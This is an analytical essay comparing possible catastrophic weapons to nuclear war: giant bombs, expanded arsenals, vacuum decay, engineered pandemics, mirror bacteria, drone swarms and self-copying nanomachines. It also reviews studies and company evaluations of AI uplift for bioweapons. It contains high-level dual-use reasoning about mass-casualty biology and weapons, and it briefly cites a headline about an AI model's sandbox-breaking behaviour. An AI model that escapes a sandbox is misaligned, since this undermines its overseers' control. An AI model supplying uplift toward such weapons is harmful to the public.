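The main military objection to giant bombs is that they do less damage for their weight. Blast spreads out in three dimensions, so the distance at which it does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the yield. The area destroyed is roughly a circle, so it grows with the square of that distance, or with yield to the power 2/3. Wellerstein gives the example of a 10-megaton bomb that does medium damage out to about 15 kilometres, and a 100-megaton bomb that does the same out to about 33. The larger bomb damages about 4.6 times the area (Wellerstein's "only a little more than twice as damaging" compares the distances), but it weighs roughly ten times as much.

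The same rule means that several small bombs destroy more area than one large bomb with the same total yield. A 100-kiloton bomb has a tenth of the yield of a one-megaton bomb but destroys 0.1^(2/3), or about 0.215, times the area. Ten of them therefore destroy about 2.15 times the area of the one-megaton bomb, if the areas they destroy don't overlap. If the rule held for a bomb as large as Sundial, about 460 one-megaton bombs would flatten as much ground as Sundial with less than a twentieth of the energy. But the rule breaks down at such yields, because the explosion blows a hole in the atmosphere. The area set on fire by heat also grows faster with yield than the area destroyed by blast, so giant bombs are less wasteful for starting fires.

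Smaller warheads were also easier to use, because they fitted into submarines and one missile could carry several, each aimed at a different target. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 then ruled out properly tested superbombs, because it banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere and very large bombs could not be tested anywhere else. The fireball of a 50-megaton explosion has a radius of about five kilometres, far too big to contain underground. The United States chose the treaty, although some of its generals had wanted bombs of 60 or even 100 megatons and the Pentagon still believed that such bombs would be much better at destroying deep bunkers. AI could weaken that argument by making weapons more accurate, since a more accurate weapon needs less yield to destroy the same target.

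### Could there be a thousand times more warheads?

The United States never built a gigaton bomb, but by 1960, about fifteen years after its first nuclear test, its stockpile had a total yield of about 20,000 megatons, twice that of Sundial.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse treat the ten-thousandfold rise in the world's explosive power between 1925 and the Cold War peak as a precedent. They give no figure for 1925, but if the peak was around 20,000 megatons, the world had about two million tons of explosives in 1925, which is plausible so soon after the First World War.

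Even so, that figure exaggerates the change in destruction, because it measures energy. Suppose that the explosives of 1925 were all in one-ton bombs and those of the Cold War in one-megaton bombs. By the 2/3 rule, the smaller bombs would destroy a hundred times as much ground for the same energy. The rise in the area that blast could destroy would then be closer to a hundredfold. (This ignores fallout, and the fact that nobody in 1925 could have dropped two million one-ton bombs in an afternoon.)

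An industrial explosion could bring a second jump. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if the world's industry grew by several orders of magnitude, nuclear arsenals could grow by a similar factor. They mention a thousandfold increase, which would take about ten doublings. If industry doubled every two and a half years, like the self-copying factories in their example, that would take 25 years. They also calculate that a $100,000 robot could do enough work to pay for itself in less than six months. If all of industry doubled every six months, a thousandfold increase would take five years.

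A thousand times today's arsenals would be about 12 million warheads. If each yielded 100 kilotons, they could do medium blast damage to an area more than twice that of all the land on Earth, based on Wellerstein's distances. Today's usable warheads could not come close to that, even if each yielded a megaton. Even without new physics, a war fought with 12 million warheads could quite possibly kill everyone, given the nuclear winter that could follow.

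Materials would slow such a build-up but probably not limit it permanently. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect no shortage of the main elements industry needs, such as iron, copper and silicon, but warheads also need plutonium or highly enriched uranium. If each warhead used as much as before, 12 million of them would need about 170 times the amount in the 70,300 warheads of 1986. Uranium is not especially rare, so the harder part would be building enough enrichment plants and reactors. Automated industry could eventually build them, though construction on that scale would be very hard to hide from rivals.

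The political obstacle is stronger. Since 1986, the world economy has more than doubled while the number of warheads has fallen by more than 80 per cent, so industrial capacity does not determine the size of arsenals. The total yield of the American stockpile fell even further, from about 20,000 megatons in 1960 to around 2,000 in 2021. Germany and Japan have no nuclear weapons, though they could afford large arsenals. Once a country can destroy everything it would want to hit, more warheads add expense and danger but little military benefit.

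That restraint could weaken during an industrial explosion. Automated production might make warheads very cheap, and if a rival built a working missile defence, the obvious response would be to build enough warheads to overwhelm it. A return to Cold War numbers, nearly six times today's, seems credible, since the superpowers reached them with 1980s industry. A thousandfold increase is much harder to believe, because no government has ever had a reason to want one.

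### Could undiscovered physics do worse?

Some physicists have considered disasters far more destructive than anything this arsenal could cause. In 1980, Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia analysed what would happen if empty space were not in its lowest possible energy state. A small region might drop to a lower state and then expand at almost the speed of light, destroying every atom it reached. They called this vacuum decay. Measurements of two heavy particles, the Higgs boson and the top quark, suggest that our vacuum may be unstable in this way, unless undiscovered particles change the calculation. In 2018, Anders Andreassen, William Frost and Matthew Schwartz estimated that the vacuum would last about 10^139 years. That figure is very uncertain, but the universe is only about 10^10 years old.

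This estimate is for decay that happens by itself, whereas a weapon would have to trigger it. Piet Hut and Martin Rees pointed out in 1983 that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, already collide with more energy than anything in an accelerator. The most energetic ones on record produce collisions dozens of times more energetic than those at CERN's largest machine, and the vacuum has not decayed. A 2000 review for an American accelerator applied similar reasoning to other imagined disasters, citing the Moon's survival through billions of years of cosmic rays.

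But nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had not survived, so its survival alone doesn't show that such disasters are rare. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom dealt with this problem in 2005 by looking at when the Earth formed. If natural disasters of this kind often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history, and the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that such disasters destroy a given planet less than once in a billion years.

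All of this is reassuring about collisions that happen in nature, but less so about a machine designed to create conditions that have never occurred in nature. Nobody has shown that such a machine is possible. A weapon that destroyed its owner along with everyone else would be useless for conquest or defence, so it would appeal only to someone who wanted to kill everybody.

Scientists' failure to think of such a weapon is weak evidence that none is possible. In 1925, a physicist could have used E = mc² to calculate the most energy a kilogram could release, but nobody had yet discovered the neutron, let alone fission. A list of future weapons drawn up that year would probably have missed the atomic bomb. But one great surprise does not make another likely, and particle physics would be among the hardest fields for AI to speed up, because its experiments are slow and expensive. Any probability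 for a weapon based on undiscovered physics would be little more than a guess.

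## Could engineered organisms kill more people than nuclear war?

A germ can spread from each victim to several more people, so the limits on a bomb's energy don't apply to it. Natural epidemics have killed hundreds of millions of people. An engineered disease could plausibly kill as many people as the lower estimates for a nuclear war, and one hypothetical kind of organism might be worse than any war. It is much less clear who could make either one, and how much AI would help them.

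### How a small attack could become a pandemic

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is 2 and an attacker infects 100 people, those 100 infect 200 more, who infect 400, and the twentieth round of infections reaches about 105 million people. If the attacker infected 10,000 people at the start instead, the outbreak would reach each size six or seven rounds sooner, or about a month if each round takes five days, but the final number of infections would hardly change. By contrast, a bomb with 100 times the yield destroys about 22 times the area.

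This only works if R is above one. If R is 0.8, the chain of infections dies out, and each initial case leads to about five cases in total, including itself. An attack that infects 100 people leads to about 500 infections and one that infects 10,000 leads to about 50,000, so the harm is again proportional to the size of the attack. Anthrax, for example, almost never spreads between people, so an anthrax weapon would infect few people beyond those directly exposed to it.

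R also falls during an epidemic, as people recover and become immune. In the simplest model, where everyone mixes evenly and nobody changes their behaviour, the share of the population that eventually catches the disease, z, is the solution of

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

If R is 2, z is about 80 per cent, so the disease would infect about 6.5 billion of the 8.2 billion people now alive. If it killed 1.5 per cent of those infected, about 100 million people would die, which is roughly the death toll of a nuclear war if the critics of nuclear winter are right. To kill five billion, it would have to be fatal in about three-quarters of infections. Real epidemics usually infect fewer people than this model predicts, because frightened people stay at home and governments close borders and distribute vaccines.

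### Would a pandemic be worse than a nuclear war?

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it, well over a thousand times as many as the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million of the world's roughly 1.8 billion people, though estimates run from 17 million to 100 million. The same death rate today would kill about 230 million. The rate would probably be lower now, since many of the victims in 1918 died of bacterial pneumonia, which doctors can now treat with antibiotics.

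Natural diseases have therefore already exceeded the lower threshold. Reaching the higher one would take something like a worldwide Black Death. A disease that killed between a third and a half of everyone alive, as the Black Death did in Europe, would cause about 2.7 to 4.1 billion deaths. That is comparable to the death toll Xia and colleagues predicted from famine after a large nuclear war. Most recent pandemics have been far milder. The World Health Organization estimates that COVID-19 caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, or about 0.2 per cent of humanity.

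Natural pandemics don't set an upper limit on how many people an engineered one could kill, because evolution favours germs that spread, whether or not they kill. HIV kills nearly everyone who goes untreated, yet it has reached every country, though over decades. Nobody has shown that a disease could spread as fast as influenza and kill most of the people it infects, but no known law of biology rules it out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists bioweapons first among the destructive technologies that very fast AI progress could bring.

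Unlike a nuclear war, a pandemic would leave cities, ports and power stations standing, although they would need enough healthy workers to keep running. It would also take months rather than hours, which would give governments time to respond if they noticed it early.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological risks, illustrated this with a fictional attack presented at the Munich Security Conference. In the story, a small dissident group uses AI to help create a new disease. According to *Arma care ar putea distruge omenirea*, in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, the outbreak reaches 13 countries within weeks and a vaccine takes just over a year, by which time 850 million people have caught the disease and 60 million have died. The researchers involved considered the scenario very plausible, but the death toll follows from its designers'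 choices about how contagious and deadly the disease was and when the vaccine arrived. An exercise like this can show officials where their plans would fail, but it isn't a forecast and doesn't show how likely such an attack is.

### Mirror bacteria

Even a terrible pandemic would probably spare some people, such as those on remote islands, those with unusual immunity, or those in communities that closed themselves off in time. Biologists have warned that one kind of organism might leave no survivors.

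Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use almost exclusively one form of each. Their proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, for example, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical bacteria in which all of these molecules have the opposite form. Their molecules would work normally with each other but would not fit those of other living things.

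In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe (*Confronting risks of mirror life*). The 38 signatories included Nobel laureates and leading synthetic biologists, and they published a 299-page technical report alongside the article. Several of them had previously regarded mirror organisms as a long-term scientific goal (The Straits Times, *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*). They changed their minds after working through the risks, which makes their warning more persuasive than one from people who had always opposed the research.

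The immune system recognises invaders largely by the shape of their molecules. A mirror bacterium's molecules would have the wrong shapes, so the body might respond weakly or too late while the bacterium multiplied. Other animals and plants also rely on recognising shapes, so one mirror bacterium might be able to infect a great many species.

Mirror bacteria might escape the viruses and microscopic predators that normally keep bacteria in check, since these too depend on molecules that fit. The bacteria might then multiply in soil and water and keep infecting people from there. McCarty and Moorhouse's *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* summarises the technical report's worst case, in which the bacteria spread around the world, fatally infect people and drive vulnerable species to extinction. In that case, people could catch the infection from their surroundings, so the reproduction number between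 people would hardly matter and quarantine would not help much. The loss of crops and livestock could also starve people who never became infected.

All of this is inference, because nobody has ever seen a mirror bacterium. It could use fewer of the nutrients around it than an ordinary bacterium can, so it might soon starve in the wild. British government science advisers have also pointed out that the mismatch between its molecules and ours could help it avoid the immune system but make it harder for it to infect ordinary cells, as kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports. Biologists can test parts of the argument with individual mirror molecules, but testing all of it would mean making the organism.

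I don't think anyone can put a reliable probability on the worst case, but the argument for caution doesn't depend on one. A release might be impossible to reverse, and we would lose relatively little by not making a living mirror cell, because chemists can make mirror molecules for medicines without one.

There should be time to act. The scientists behind the warning estimated in 2024 that the capability was at least a decade away and would need major advances and a lot of money. The Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, one of the signatories, says it is "probably quite some ways off", and *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years, depending on how many steps prove hard. If AI made all this research ten times faster, that range would shrink to between one and five years. The range would probably shrink by less, because much of the work has to happen in laboratories, but governments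 could still have far less warning than those estimates suggest.

The warning about mirror life has won unusually broad support. By 2025, John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, was saying that almost everyone agreed it was a very bad idea. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, adds that preventing it is proving harder than one might expect. In 2026, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board warned that the consequences could be catastrophic. In July, the American research organisation RAND proposed a strategy for preventing anyone from creating mirror life, and in September specialists met in Singapore to discuss the risks and possible rules. Most of the proposals would still allow research on mirror molecules, but it is difficult to decide where that research should stop, because a series of harmless experiments could gradually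 make the last step to mirror life easy.

Whoever released mirror bacteria as a weapon would have no more protection from them than anyone else, which is also the drawback of using vacuum decay. A disaster therefore seems more likely to come from an accident than from a government's attack.

### Has AI made novices more dangerous?

Mirror bacteria are some way off, but people can already ask AI systems for help with ordinary biology. Researchers call the resulting increase in what a person or group can do "uplift". The best AI systems now outscore experts on many written biology tests. But these tests measure knowledge, and an attacker would need to succeed in a laboratory.

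*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. Earlier uplift studies often involved only eight to ten people, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory in summer 2025. The participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together imitated part of the process of producing a virus.

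Half the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other half could use only the internet. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks | 5.2 per cent (4 of 77) | 6.6 per cent (5 of 76) |
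| Experts' forecast for the core tasks | 27.0 per cent | 12.0 per cent |
| Researchers' own planning assumption | 40.4 per cent | 18.8 per cent |
| Completed the single task with the clearest gain | 68.8 per cent | 55.3 per cent |

The trial's main result was that AI did not measurably help novices finish the core tasks, which surprised nearly everyone who had tried to predict it. But only nine people finished, so the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The group with AI succeeded 0.79 times as often as the other, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

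After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also got further through the tasks, doing better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. These results suggest a modest benefit, but they come from analyses less rigorous than the main comparison.

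The AI models often gave wrong answers that novices couldn't recognise as wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, possibly because watching someone do a procedure teaches more than reading instructions. The participants who used AI most did no better than the others on the one task where the researchers could check this.

The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn untrained people into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence about what attackers could do now, because newer models are much better and people are getting better at using them. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately, whereas a real attacker would have to set up a laboratory and make the whole project work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

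### Genomes written by AI

A more capable attacker might want AI to design a new pathogen rather than explain how to make a known one. The clearest demonstration of AI design so far involves bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria but not people. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues used AI models called Evo to write complete phage genomes. The models had learned from existing phage genomes much as a chatbot learns from text.

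The team posted its results in 2025 and published them in *Science* in 2026. Of about 300 designs it tested, 16 produced working phages. One used a protein from a distantly related phage to package its DNA, which suggests the models could do more than make small changes to a familiar sequence.

The researchers made the problem as easy and safe as they could. Their template was ΦX174, a tiny phage that biologists have studied for decades. Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* notes that in 1977 it became the first organism or virus with a DNA genome to be fully sequenced. A review of the preprint, published by PREreview, praised the laboratory work but pointed out that the team had not compared the AI's designs with those from simpler methods. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the success was due to the AI.

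Designing a new human disease would be much harder than designing a small phage. Larger genomes have more parts that must work together, and even a working virus may not be contagious or harmful. Researchers can test hundreds of phages on a dish of bacteria overnight, but they have no comparable test of how a virus would spread through a human population. Still, nobody had shown that AI could write a whole working genome until 2025, when the first attempt produced 16. I take that as a reason to expect steady progress, but not as evidence that a designed pandemic is close.

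### What do the AI companies' own tests show?

The newest evidence on general-purpose AI comes from the companies that build it. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can help with known weapons and CB-2 if it can contribute enough to creating new ones.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 placed both models above the CB-1 threshold but below CB-2. Anthropic said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. On 1 September, it reached the same conclusion "with some uncertainty" about the next versions. Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again reported that the model's weaknesses limited its ability to replace scarce human experts.

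The latest model is Mythos 5.2, released in November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which teams of experts had 16 hours to work on a difficult scientific problem with the model's help. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without it, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Of the 16 people who worked on a problem about phages, 13 said they could not have finished in time without the model. Yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing research and analysing data, but its output overstated how original its ideas were and was often wrong about which technical details mattered.

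These findings suggest that AI is already saving experts a great deal of time without yet supplying the judgement needed for a new weapon. They are also more consistent with the trial of novices than they first appear, because someone who understands a subject can spot bad answers and ask better questions. The same model may therefore help an expert much more than a beginner. In September, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. This does not establish that the scientists intended to build a weapon, but it does show why a trial with undergraduates can't settle the matter.

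Whether a model is "below the threshold" also depends on how the threshold is defined, and Anthropic has changed its definition. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the company's second threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make new weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists this among the changes to its policy. The company acknowledges that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift, so they may well have met the old definition. The new definition is arguably more precise, but a company that changes a threshold as its products approach it should expect some suspicion.

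Outsiders have also criticised the tests. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that Anthropic relied heavily on labour-intensive exercises, and that the newest automated test for the second threshold dated from May. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of that threshold, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what result would have crossed it. He expects a model to overcome the remaining weaknesses eventually, and doubts that this method will give advance warning. For now, Anthropic limits the risk with filters that block most biology research tasks in Fable 5.2, the publicly available version of the model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

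### Why haven't biological attacks killed more people?

Biological terrorism has killed very few people, despite decades of worry about it. Sceptics can point to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people by releasing nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Before that attack, the cult had spent years trying to use biological weapons. It had trained scientists, plenty of money and little interference from the police, yet investigators have never linked any deaths to its biological attacks.

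Governments have also struggled to make such weapons. The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studied the Soviet and American programmes, argues that much of the necessary skill is tacit, meaning people learn it through practice and can't fully write it down. Teams lose it when members leave, and secrecy makes it harder to share. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and is best known for a 1979 accident in which anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people nearby.

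The trial by Hong and colleagues supports the sceptics on this point, since 144 of the 153 participants failed to finish the core tasks even with a good laboratory and two months to practise. But technology can make tacit skill less of an obstacle. AI that watches people work and corrects their mistakes could teach it faster, and robots could eventually make some of it unnecessary. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's MI5, warned in October 2026 that AI could radically change the scale of the biological weapons threat, partly by giving people knowledge they could not otherwise get.

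Aum's failure is also only one case, from thirty years ago, and rich groups that want mass death are too rare to generalise from. The Soviet state programme was slow and expensive, but it eventually produced biological weapons on a very large scale. The American programme concentrated on diseases that rarely spread between people, because commanders wanted weapons they could aim. Its record is therefore weak evidence of what a government could do if it wanted to start a pandemic.

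Few governments would want to use a contagious weapon, because it could spread back and kill their own people. This is probably the best reason to expect states not to use one. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the treaty banning them was signed, partly because its leaders saw little military value in them. But the risk is less likely to deter a group that welcomes its own destruction, or a government that believes it could protect its own population first. It also didn't stop the Soviet Union from secretly expanding its biological weapons programme after signing the treaty.

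The fear that a pathogen would spread back to its users does not prevent accidents. In 1977, an influenza virus that had disappeared twenty years earlier returned almost unchanged. Many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, and nobody seems to have intended the pandemic that followed. It killed about 700,000 people, several times as many as the atomic bombs killed at Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

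## Could drone swarms or nanotechnology match nuclear arms?

Small machines could kill on a nuclear scale only if somebody made enormous numbers of them, or made machines that could copy themselves as germs do inside their victims. Armed drones already kill people in Ukraine every day, but killing a hundred million would probably take an industry hundreds of times larger than Ukraine's. Self-copying machines would need something like atomically precise manufacturing, the most ambitious form of nanotechnology, in which hypothetical machinery would build objects by placing molecules exactly. Such machinery might do far more harm than drones, but nobody knows how to build it.

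### One drone for every person

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse write that one large aircraft hangar could hold a lethal, insect-sized drone for every person alive, and that an attacker might therefore build such a force quickly and in secret.

If each device takes up 10 cubic centimetres, roughly the size of a large beetle, 8.2 billion of them would fill 82,000 cubic metres. They would fit in the hangar described in the paper's footnote, which measures 76 by 180 by 19 metres, or about 260,000 cubic metres, and take up about a third of it. The footnote's calculation uses a bigger drone, 4 by 4 by 2 centimetres, but gives its volume as 16 cubic centimetres instead of 32. At the correct volume, the footnote's ten billion drones would need 320,000 cubic metres and would not fit.

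But volume is a poor measure of a threat. Oxfam estimates that the world's factories make about 12 billion bullets a year, more than one for each person, and nobody considers this an extinction risk. Making 8.2 billion flying machines would be much harder. The world makes about 1.2 billion smartphones a year. At that rate, making the drones would take nearly seven years, and an industry that size would be impossible to hide today. Even at five grams each, the drones would weigh 41,000 tonnes in total, and carrying them to where people live would take about 340 flights by one of the largest cargo aircraft.

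The drones would then have to fly to their victims. The bumblebee-sized robot that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite draws its power through a wire. One version of the Black Hornet, a palm-sized helicopter that armies use for reconnaissance, weighs 33 grams, flies for about 25 minutes and carries no weapon. Anything smaller would probably have to start close to its victims, and bad weather would ground it. It would also have to find people, who spend most of their time indoors. Those who survived the first hours would stay there, behind doors that a beetle-sized machine cannot break down.

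Better engineering could ease most of these problems. But each one raises the number of drones an attacker needs, and the hangar calculation is based on one drone per person and no misses.

### Are swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, sees the crucial difference between autonomous drones and bullets as the bullet's need for a person to aim it. In 2017, he and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which tiny autonomous drones kill activists and politicians. The drones' fictional manufacturer claims that $25 million worth of them could wipe out half a city.

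Russell explains the reasoning behind the film in the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms and the Riskiest Aspects* (2021). Killing on a large scale has usually required many people to carry it out. If weapons choose their own targets, an attacker can launch a thousand times as many attacks by buying a thousand times as many weapons. Russell compares this to Google, which answers billions of searches by adding computers rather than staff.

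The weapons analyst Zachary Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, reached a similar conclusion about swarms that are both armed and fully autonomous. The US government alone has used twenty definitions of "weapon of mass destruction", so he looked instead at what sets such weapons apart from ordinary ones: how much harm they do, whether they can spare civilians, and whether they kill in an unusual way, as disease and radiation do.

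Kallenborn argues that a big enough drone swarm can pass any threshold of harm, and gives the example of 10,000 drones with large bombs and missiles. But 10,000 ordinary bombers would pass it too, and only a few hundred caused mass deaths in the 1945 raid on Tokyo. The size of a swarm therefore matters less than whether drones make such killing much cheaper or allow far fewer people to carry it out.

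Kallenborn's evidence that swarms are easy to enlarge is also weak. His essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point notes that Intel flew 100 drones together in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. A display in Shenzhen in 2024 used more than 10,000. But drones in light shows follow paths programmed in advance, and nobody is trying to stop them. They also don't meet the definition of a swarm in Kallenborn's own study, which requires drones to share information and change their behaviour in response.

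He also argued that autonomous swarms could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians, and that doing so might require near-human AI, which he thought unlikely in the near future. This argument is weaker now that AI has improved so much. But better recognition would not make the swarms safe. Russell points out that someone could still build careless systems and use them against civilians. An attacker who wanted to massacre civilians could also use accurate recognition to find them.

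Swarms fail Kallenborn's third test because they kill with ordinary explosives and bullets, so ordinary defences can work against them. Kallenborn cites a 2019 count of 537 counter-drone systems on the market. He expects swarms to be effective against unprotected people but a poor substitute for nuclear weapons as a deterrent, because a government can't be sure its swarms will get past defences.

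Kallenborn's overall comparison is therefore much more modest than the hangar claim. The summary of his talk in START's *Swarms of Mass Destruction* likens swarms to chemical weapons, biological weapons that don't spread between people, and perhaps low-yield nuclear weapons. Elsewhere, he writes that swarms are unlikely to do as much harm as most major nuclear weapons. Someone can call swarms weapons of mass destruction and still think that one hydrogen bomb would do more harm than any swarm a state could build soon.

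Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology at the Washington think tank CNAS, rejected the film's whole premise as "very much science fiction" (CNAS, 2017). He disputed four assumptions: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence would work, that governments couldn't keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks (Mind Matters, 2018).

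Events have undermined Scharre's first objection more than the others. Russia and Ukraine now make small armed drones by the million, although they build them for the battlefield. The war has also shown that defences work. Terrorists have obtained drones, and Islamic State carried out more than 100 drone attacks in one month during the battle for Mosul, but no group has managed anything like the attacks in the film.

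Russell expects small drones to spread as Kalashnikov rifles did, and some 75 million of those rifles are now in private hands. He notes that companies already sell autonomous weapons openly, whereas nobody sells biological ones. Kallenborn agrees about simple quadcopters but doubts that the most advanced swarms would spread so widely. He also writes in *Swarming Drones* that drone swarms need a strong industrial base to sustain them. If so, a small group might be able to carry out a massacre with drones, but only an industrial power could attempt anything on the scale of a nuclear war.

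In 2021, Russell also estimated that an effort like the Manhattan Project could produce mass swarm weapons in less than two years. *The more than human biopolitics of swarming* reports that at least eleven states had announced military swarm programmes by that year. More than five years later, no government has publicly shown a mass swarm weapon. This doesn't refute Russell's estimate, because no government is known to have made an effort on that scale.

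### What drones have done in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a much better guide to what drones cost and achieve than any light show. Ukraine made about two million drones in 2024. The small ones that pilots steer into their targets through a video link cost around $500 each. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, reported in February 2025 that such drones accounted for most of the Russian equipment Ukraine was destroying, although 60 to 80 per cent of the drones never reached their targets.

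The Russian news outlets Meduza and Mediazona estimate that roughly 100,000 Russian soldiers died in 2024. Even if drones had killed all of them, that would be about 20 drones, or $10,000, per death. This figure is very crude, because many of the drones only carried cameras and the price leaves out the pilots. At that rate, killing 100 million people would take two billion drones, a thousand times what Ukraine made that year, and cost about $1 trillion, roughly what the United States spends on its armed forces annually.

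At the same rate, an attacker with the film's $25 million would kill about 2,500 people. To kill half of a city of a million for that sum, drones would have to be 200 times more cost-effective, for instance if each cost $50 instead of $500 and every one killed somebody. Neither change would break a law of physics. Civilians caught by surprise would also be easier to kill than Russian soldiers, who expect attack and take cover, but that advantage would shrink quickly once people knew what was happening.

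Larger drones have killed few people for their numbers. On the night of 7 September 2025, Russia launched 810 drones and decoys at Ukraine, a record at the time. Ukraine's air force said it shot down or jammed 747 of them, and at least four people died. Russia launched tens of thousands of long-range drones in 2025, and UN monitors reported in January 2026 that all weapons, not only drones, had killed about 2,500 Ukrainian civilians that year. Russia aimed many of the drones at power stations and other infrastructure, so these figures don't show how many people it could have killed if it had used them only to kill.

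Drones do best when they surprise the defender. In June 2025, Ukraine hid 117 of them in lorries, drove them deep into Russia and attacked several bomber bases. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials put the number at about 20, with around 10 destroyed. The damage was worth far more than the drones cost. But each drone had its own human operator, so the raid did not demonstrate the scaling that worries Russell.

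MacAskill and Moorhouse write that building and operating a swarm is currently much cheaper than protecting against one. This was true when defenders fired $4 million Patriot missiles at drones that cost perhaps $35,000, but it is less true of newer defences. Ukraine now uses interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. Britain says its DragonFire laser costs about £10 a shot, though a laser can hit only one target at a time and works poorly in fog. In August 2025, the American company Epirus disabled 49 drones with a single microwave pulse. The company ran that demonstration itself, and such weapons have a short range, but adding more drones wouldn't help much against a weapon that can disable dozens at once.

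MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that drones may favour the attacker, but the work they cite, by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, is less one-sided. Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled invasions and cyberattacks and found that growing investment on both sides helps the attacker at first, while the defence still has gaps, and helps the defender later, once those gaps are closed. If drones follow the same pattern, the danger is greatest early on. Most cities have hardly any defence against drones today.

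### Machines that build with molecules

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed machines far smaller than any drone. His "assemblers" would position reactive molecules so that they bonded where the designer wanted. In principle, the assemblers could build almost any stable structure, atom by atom.

Building things atom by atom is slow because atoms are so small. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² of them, so an assembler that placed a million atoms a second would need 1.6 billion years to build one gram. Drexler's solution was for assemblers to build more assemblers. If each one copied itself every 1,000 seconds, a single assembler would become 68 billion in ten hours. They would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they didn't run out of raw materials long before then.

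Drexler arrived at the idea later called "grey goo" in the same way. He warned that tough, omnivorous replicators could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. The idea reached a wider public in April 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired*. Joy feared that nanotechnology, genetics and robotics would put mass destruction within reach of individuals, and argued that scientists should give up some kinds of research.

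That same month, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated how fast such a disaster could go. Replicators need energy and materials, have to travel, and give off heat in everything they do. Freitas assumed that turning a kilogram of living matter into machines would take about 100 megajoules. Replicators that consumed the whole biosphere in about 20 months would then warm the planet by around 4°C. As a rough check, the living world contains about a trillion tonnes of dry matter. Processing it all in that time would release about four watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, close to the extra heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Slower replicators would produce less heat at any moment and be harder to spot, but they would leave more time to respond.

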